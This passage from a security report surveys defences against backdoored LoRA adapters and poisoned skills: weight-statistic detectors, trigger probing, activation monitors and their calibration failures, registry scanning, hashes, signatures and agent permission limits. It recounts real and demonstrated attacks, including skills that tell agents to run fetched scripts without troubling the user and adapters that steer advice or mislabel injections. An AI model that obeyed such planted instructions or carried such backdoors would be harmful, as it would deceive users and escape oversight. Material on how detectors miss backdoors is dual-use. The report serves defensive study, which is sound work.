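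This method needs no trigger and never runs the model, so a hub could check every upload. But the poisoned adapters in the final test used the same two kinds of trigger as those in training, so the perfect score doesn't show that the classifier would recognise a different attack. The researchers also trained a separate classifier for each model family and assumed that the attacker wasn't trying to evade it. The most informative statistic was the largest share in Qwen, entropy in Gemma and the extreme values in Llama, which suggests that backdoors don't leave the same mark in every model family.

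*PEFTGuard* (2024) trains a classifier on the adapter's weights themselves instead of a few statistics, using a purpose-built collection of clean and backdoored adapters for training and testing. The paper reports that the classifier also worked on attacks, adapter ranks and adapter types absent from its training, and that it withstood several attempts at evasion. However, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers made backdoors harder to detect in a model's weights, so a good result against known attacks offers limited reassurance.

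*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) provides evidence that weight statistics don't transfer well. Its adapters turned a model into a classifier for prompt injections, and the backdoor made the model label injections that contained the trigger as harmless. With 25 poisoned examples, the attack worked every time on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed around 95%.

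One statistic, how much the size of the change varied from one weight matrix to another, separated clean and poisoned adapters perfectly on that model (AUROC 1.000). On a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, the AUROC fell to 0.65, not far above chance. The adapters' random starting values affected the statistic more than the poison did. The 0.65 figure is a rough estimate because the larger model had only four clean adapters for comparison.

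Changing the adapter's rank also caused errors. The threshold chosen for rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. This problem is easier to fix, since the adapter's configuration file gives the rank and an auditor can set a separate threshold for each rank.

Lelle also found that the backdoor depended mainly on the feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately, and much less on one of the attention matrices. A detector that checks only attention matrices could therefore miss a backdoor that an attacker had confined to the feed-forward matrices.

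### Probing an adapter's behaviour

Another approach is to run the adapter with many possible triggers. Lelle put a range of phrases in front of known prompt injections and measured how often the classifier labelled the injections harmless. The average rate over all phrases and the gap between the most effective phrase and the rest served as warning signs.

The auditor doesn't have to guess the exact trigger, because the model often responds to related phrases too. An adapter trained with a citation of one internet standard as its trigger also responded to citations of other standards in the same series, with an average attack success rate of 96%. The rate was 17% for citations from other organisations, even when they had the same layout. A set of probes that included phrases close to the trigger separated poisoned and clean adapters perfectly. Without such phrases, probing still caught 83%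 to 87% of the poisoned adapters with no false positives.

The same threshold worked on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and on a small Llama model, so probing transferred between models better than the weight statistic did, but the Llama test covered only four adapters. The backdoor in the Llama model responded to a common word at the start of the trigger rather than to the name of the standard, so an auditor would need a varied set of probes.

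When the trigger was a longer phrase made of everyday words, the model learned to respond to that combination, and no other kind of phrase set off the payload. The gap between the best probe and the rest then gave no warning. The auditor also had the advantage of knowing that the payload would be a wrong label. Someone probing a general chat adapter wouldn't know which change in its answers to count.

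### Checking each input as the adapter runs

If a detector flags a whole adapter, the buyer may have to throw it away, so a false positive is expensive. *LoRAScan* (Obidov and Guo, 2026) proposes keeping the adapter and rejecting suspicious inputs. Its monitor reads the output of the adapter's matrix A, which compresses the model's activations before matrix B expands them. A trigger tends to produce a large spike in this output at a few tokens, while the rest of the input looks ordinary.

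For each place where the adapter changes the model, the monitor calculates

spike score = M × ln(1 + M/a)

where M is the largest activation over the input's tokens and a is the average. If a is 2, a maximum of 4 gives a score of 4.4, and a maximum of 10 gives 17.9. The monitor runs 40 clean prompts beforehand and keeps the 5% of places whose scores vary least. It then puts their scores on a common scale, averages them for each new input, and rejects the input if the average is far above its normal value.

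The researchers tested 75 backdoored adapters for five models. The monitor rejected 98.49% of 12,475 triggered inputs and accepted 96.59% of 12,475 clean ones. Choosing the steadiest places to monitor was important, because the monitor rejected only 81.24% of triggered inputs when it covered every place and 54.94% when it covered a random 5% of places. Each check took about 30 milliseconds.

At this rate, a service receiving 10,000 ordinary requests a day would wrongly reject about 341 of them. The rate is about 34 times the roughly 0.1% that the threshold would have produced if the scores of clean inputs followed a normal distribution. The calibration prompts came from a general instruction dataset, so a specialised service might see even more false alarms.

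All the triggers in this test were words or phrases, so the results don't show whether a whole topic would produce the same spike. Obidov and Guo also suggest that an attacker could train an adapter to smooth its activations, but they didn't test this.

They compared the monitor with further training on clean data, which reduced the backdoors' average activation rate from 97.36% to 9.09%. This training worked much better here than on the agent backdoors described earlier, but the results varied widely between models. It also increased the rate of unwanted behaviour on ordinary inputs from 3.24% to 7.84%.

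### The cost of poor calibration

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, apply a similar idea to complete models. Subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned weights gives ΔW, and the monitor keeps the 20 strongest directions of change from each of two matrices in every layer. As the model runs, it compares each token's activations a with each direction u:

cosine similarity = (a · u) / (length of a × length of u)

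The monitor first processes ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest similarity for each direction. It flags any later input with a similarity outside one of these ranges, then widens that range to include the new value.

In the researchers' own tests, the monitor flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations in eight of nine set-ups, with false positive rates below 1%. In the ninth it flagged 66.7%. The researchers think this was because the trigger words were common in the calibration conversations, so the monitor had learned to treat them as normal. When they repeated that test with different trigger words, the monitor did much better.

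The method can also give a buyer some idea of what a model's makers trained it on. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three popular models and had GPT-5.1 describe the ones that produced extreme values. Several of Qwen 2.5's directions concerned emoji, and in a separate test the model used emoji in 50% of suitable replies, compared with 26% and 6% for the other two models. This kind of search would reveal a backdoor only if the trigger appeared in the conversations.

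Boisvert and colleagues tested the monitor on agents whose base models already had a backdoor, and it performed far worse:

| Benchmark | Calibration data | Attacks flagged | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 1,000 examples, mostly general tool use | 100% | 97% |
| WebArena | 10,000 web browsing records | 100% | 100% |

A detector that flags everything will catch every attack, so the perfect detection rates mean very little.

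Boisvert and colleagues blame the mismatch between the calibration data and the agents' actual work. On τ-Bench, the monitor's normal range came mainly from general tool use, so ordinary airline bookings fell outside it. Better data may be hard to find, because the monitor flagged every harmless WebArena task even though the browsing records used for calibration came from the same websites.

The amount of data matters as well. Zhong and Raghunathan show that if calibration and later use involve the same kind of input, the false positive rate is at most about

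2t / n

where t is the number of directions and n is the number of inputs already processed. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate of 1% would take about 256,000 inputs. The real rate can be much lower than this limit, as it was in their own tests. A company could collect suitable inputs from its own users, but only after putting the suspect model into service.

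## Marketplace review, version control and limits on permissions

Few people who download a dataset, model or skill run a data filter or a weight audit on it. Most rely on the hosting site to check it. The large sites run checks, but their documentation describes searches for malicious code and prohibited content, not for behaviour a model has learned.

### What the platforms check

Before a builder can share a GPT widely, OpenAI may check it automatically against its policies and sharing rules, according to OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs*. When the store opened, OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store* described review by people as well as software. *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing* explains that OpenAI can restrict a GPT that seems to break its usage policies or brand guidelines, and that the builder can edit it or, in some cases, appeal. Such checks could catch an assistant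 that advertises fraud, but they might well miss a travel assistant with one hidden sentence about a hotel chain, because that sentence looks much like an honest builder's instructions.

A builder can also change a GPT after publishing it. Edits go into a draft, and pressing "Update" applies them to the live version. The help page describes no new check when a builder does this. A company can let its staff view the settings of a GPT it shares internally, but this option is not available for GPTs shared publicly.

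The plugins that are replacing GPTs go through a fuller review process. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, makers upload a package, fix any problems the automated checks find, and then submit it for review. To change a skill in the plugin later, they must upload a new package. But a plugin can also connect to an MCP server, an outside service that gives the model tools or data, and eligible changes to that server go live after automated checks alone.

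These rules don't cover the data that customers upload for fine-tuning. In the experiments described earlier, OpenAI's service accepted harmful and poisoned data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Those results don't show whether it would catch such data now. Even a good content filter would have trouble with the relabelled hotel reviews, because wrongly labelling a review "Positive" doesn't break any content rule.

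According to *Malware Scanning*, Hugging Face scans every file in a repository each time somebody changes it. If a scan finds an unsafe file, the site shows visitors a warning. A file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. *Pickle Scanning*, also from Hugging Face, describes two of the scans. One uses an ordinary antivirus program. The other covers pickle, a common format for model weights that can run code as it loads, and lists the outside code each pickle file calls. Hugging Face warns that this is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final judgement to the user.

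Hugging Face also uses scanners from other companies. The scanner described in its *Third-party scanner*, from the security company JFrog, checks whether any code it finds in a model file is harmful. VirusTotal (2025) names data poisoning and hidden backdoors among the risks when announcing that its results would appear on Hugging Face, but the tools it lists all inspect code or unsafe file formats. A dataset with 50 relabelled complaints contains neither, so it should pass all these scans.

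The scans can miss malicious code too. In November 2026 an account published a fake model that had no weights, only a configuration file pointing to the attacker's programs. Hugging Face gave no warning about it, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The programs could run only if the user had allowed the model to execute its own code.

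Skill registries rely largely on security companies to scan skills. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) lists scanners from Gen, Socket and Snyk on Vercel's skills.sh, while ClawHub uses VirusTotal. These scanners read instructions as well as code, which suits skills because they have no weights that could hide a backdoor. But Trail of Bits, itself a security company, got malicious skills past all of them. In research cited by The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, seven major scanners agreed on fewer than one in 500 of their combined flags.

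### Two skills that changed after approval

A scan covers the files as they are on the day it runs. Two cases from the summer of 2026 show how an attacker can use the time after a scan and before an agent acts.

The first was a demonstration by the security company AIR. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traces it to a report that Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo of AIR published on 22 June. They wrote a skill for designing web pages with Stitch, a real Google tool. In it, they told the agent to install Stitch's software without troubling the user, by following documentation at a web address that belonged to AIR. The address was the only thing wrong with the skill, and Hoppe points out that an honest author might have written the same instructions.

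At first the address led to Google's genuine documentation. The scanners that AIR tried, including those from Cisco, NVIDIA and skills.sh, marked the skill as safe. AIR also advertised the skill on Instagram and got it accepted into a collection with about 36,000 stars on GitHub, so the skill appeared to share the collection's popularity. Once people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with instructions for the agent to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR.

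AIR counted about 26,000 agents this way. The Hacker News (2026) warns that nobody else has confirmed the figure and that AIR was launching its own managed skill marketplace at the time. The method is better supported than the number, because Hoppe could still read the skill on GitHub in September. SiliconANGLE reports another AIR estimate, that more than 17,800 public add-ons with 6.7 million installations draw instructions from unverified outside sources. Most of these add-ons are probably not malicious, but their users are exposed to the same kind of change.

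The second case was a real attack, the cloned skills with 1.7 million installs mentioned earlier. Zenity Labs originally reported it in *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*. The attacker copied Paperclip, a popular AI tool that comes with its own skills, under an account name close to the real one.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Installs on display |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July | Clean copies of the skills appeared on skills.sh | 2,264 for one skill |
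| 6 July | The attacker added malicious code to the surrounding software, but not to the skills | – |
| 11 July | The attacker added a malicious setup guide in seven places | 46,600 across six skills |
| 30 July | The attacker made the software run malicious code on installation | – |
| 2 August | Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills and repositories | Over 1.7 million in total |

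The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. The harmful command was in the setup guide, which the agent opened only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. The command fetched a program that searched the computer for passwords and keys.

Zenity is a security vendor too, and has an interest in showing that the threat is serious. But the two hosting companies acted on its report, and other people had already found related malware from the same attacker. The install figure is weaker evidence because it counts installs rather than people, and adds up several skills that one person might have installed together.

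### Fixed versions and file hashes

A user can avoid silent changes by fixing a version, which means telling the software to keep using one particular copy instead of the newest. A hash makes it possible to check that copy. It is a short string that software calculates from a file's contents, and any change to the file produces a different one. If H is the hash function, the check is

H(file about to run) = H(file that somebody reviewed)

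When the two match, the file is almost certainly the one the reviewer saw, but the match doesn't show that the reviewer was right. Someone who reviewed the Paperclip skills on 5 July and pinned that version would have kept the clean files, but someone who first installed them on 12 July would have pinned the malicious ones.

Checking a hash would not have protected users against AIR's skill, because the skill's own files never changed. Users would also have needed to save a copy of the linked page, pin that copy, and stop the agent from fetching the live page. They can't do this for an outside service, which its operator can change at any time.

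It is hard to fix the version of everything a skill relies on. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, analysed 1.43 million skills and found that 8.92% depend on other skills, 15.48% on software packages and 22.25% on external services. Few declare a version. More than half (58.73%) share their name with another skill, so a name isn't enough to identify one. When one skill reuses another, it also takes on that skill's packages. For the two main package collections, over 70% of the packages came in this way and were missing from the skill's own declarations. Jia and colleagues recommend a record that lists the source and exact version of every dependency, as ordinary software projects often have.

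Staying on a fixed version also means the user stops receiving security repairs. An early version isn't always clean, since two of the malicious model files from November had the Windows program attached from the first upload.

Hashes can also help if somebody breaks into the platform. In July 2026 attackers used a malicious dataset to run code inside Hugging Face's systems. The company found no evidence that they had altered public models or datasets, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. Anyone who had recorded hashes before the breach could check their downloads without relying on that finding.

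Hashes can also identify files already reported as malicious. VirusTotal (2026) describes a monitor for OpenClaw that scans files as they reach the agent. For instruction files such as SKILL.md, it looks up only the hash by default, to avoid uploading private prompts. This lookup would find no match for a newly written malicious skill.

### What a signature proves

A hash shows that a file is unchanged, but not who made it. To show who made it, a publisher can sign the file with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Hugging Face lets users sign their uploads this way. According to its documentation, a signature guarantees a file's origin but not its safety.

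The origin may also be misleading. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (May 2026) described a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter that repeated the original's description almost word for word. The copy installed a program that steals passwords, and it had over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. Its publisher could have signed every file, but the valid signature would have proved only that the files came from an account called Open-OSS. A buyer has to get the right account name from somewhere else, such as the original maker's website.

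The Paperclip attacker produced a true record of origin for a malicious package. PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, can automatically confirm which GitHub project a package came from. The attacker's project displayed harmless source code, but its publishing process sent PyPI a different file that the attacker had uploaded by hand. A stronger record would also have to show that the package was built from the displayed code.

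Even a perfect record can't show that a dataset's rows are harmless, though it can identify the publisher and show that nobody has changed a row since publication. The publisher may not know whether the rows are harmless either. Anthropic's own business-skills data made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. A signature is still useful to a buyer who finds a poisoned row, because it identifies whose other datasets to check.

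### Renewed review and removal

Hugging Face's policy of scanning after every change is sensible, as is OpenAI's requirement for a new upload when a plugin's skills change. A new scan on 11 July could in principle have caught the Paperclip setup guide if the scanner also read secondary files. Nothing in AIR's package would have prompted a new scan, so a registry would need to rescan linked pages on a schedule. A careful attacker might still show the scanner a clean page and the agent a malicious one.

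How closely people watch a registry also matters. When the Paperclip attacker put two packages containing similar password-stealing code on PyPI, people reported the first within two hours and the second within one. The skills stayed up for 22 days after they became malicious, and were on their registry's trending list for much of that time.

Removal can be quick after a report. Vercel and Microsoft took down the Paperclip skills within 12 hours, and Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories in the November case on the day they appeared. However, *Technical Report* (2026), which covers the 3,984 skills in Snyk's count, found that at least eight of the confirmed malicious ones were still on ClawHub at publication.

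Taking down a listing doesn't remove existing copies. Zenity Labs warns that the Paperclip instructions may remain in other collections and on users' machines, and TechRadar notes that users have to delete them by hand. Jia and colleagues found copies of a known malicious skill in someone else's repository. Users therefore need a notice that lists the exact versions affected and tells them to replace any passwords or keys the agent could reach. A registry that only counts installs may have no record of whom to notify. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion, which can warn visitors, but people who have already downloaded the files have little reason to check it.

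A hosted assistant is easier to withdraw than a poisoned dataset, since the provider can switch the assistant off for everyone at once. Deleting the dataset has no effect on models that people have already trained on it.

### Limiting what an agent can do

If all these checks fail, the damage depends on what the agent can do. Unit 42 points out that a malicious skill has the agent's full authority, but the user can reduce that authority in advance. For example, an agent that summarises hotel reviews only needs to read one folder, so the user can deny it access to their email account and cloud passwords.

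Confining the agent to the project folder would have blocked part of the Paperclip malware's search for passwords and keys. On a Mac or Linux machine, the malware looked in 127 places, 71 in the user's home folder and 56 in the current project. The restriction would have protected the 71 places in the home folder but not the 56 in the project, so the user would also have to keep passwords and keys out of the project.

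Blocking outbound connections adds a second barrier. All the versions of that malware sent stolen data to the attacker's own domain, so an agent that could contact only a short list of approved addresses might have run the malware without leaking anything. But approved sites also need separate rules for downloads and uploads. The fake model of November 2026 sent stolen data to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, which machines must be able to reach if they load models from it. ThreatRoundup advises letting these machines download from the site but not upload to it. Blocking connections does not help when the agent has a legitimate way to send data, as with the email skill that secretly copied messages to the skill's author.

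For actions like that, the software can make the agent wait for a person's approval before it sends a message, deletes files, spends money or installs a program. The software has to enforce the wait, because AIR's skill included an instruction not to involve the user, and a model might follow it. The person also needs to see the actual command and recipient rather than the agent's description of them. Even then, somebody who approves dozens of routine requests a day may stop reading them. The agent's permissions made no difference in the November attack that relied on users pasting a command themselves.

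These limits do little against biased advice, because the user has allowed the model to give advice. A travel assistant with a hidden instruction to favour one hotel chain needs no password or outside connection to recommend it. If the user has to approve the booking, the screen will show a real hotel at the correct price, but not the better one that the assistant left out. A medical model that has learned to advise against vaccination takes no action that anyone could block. To notice the problem, the user would have to compare the advice with an independent source, and a fluent, plausible answer gives them little reason to do so.
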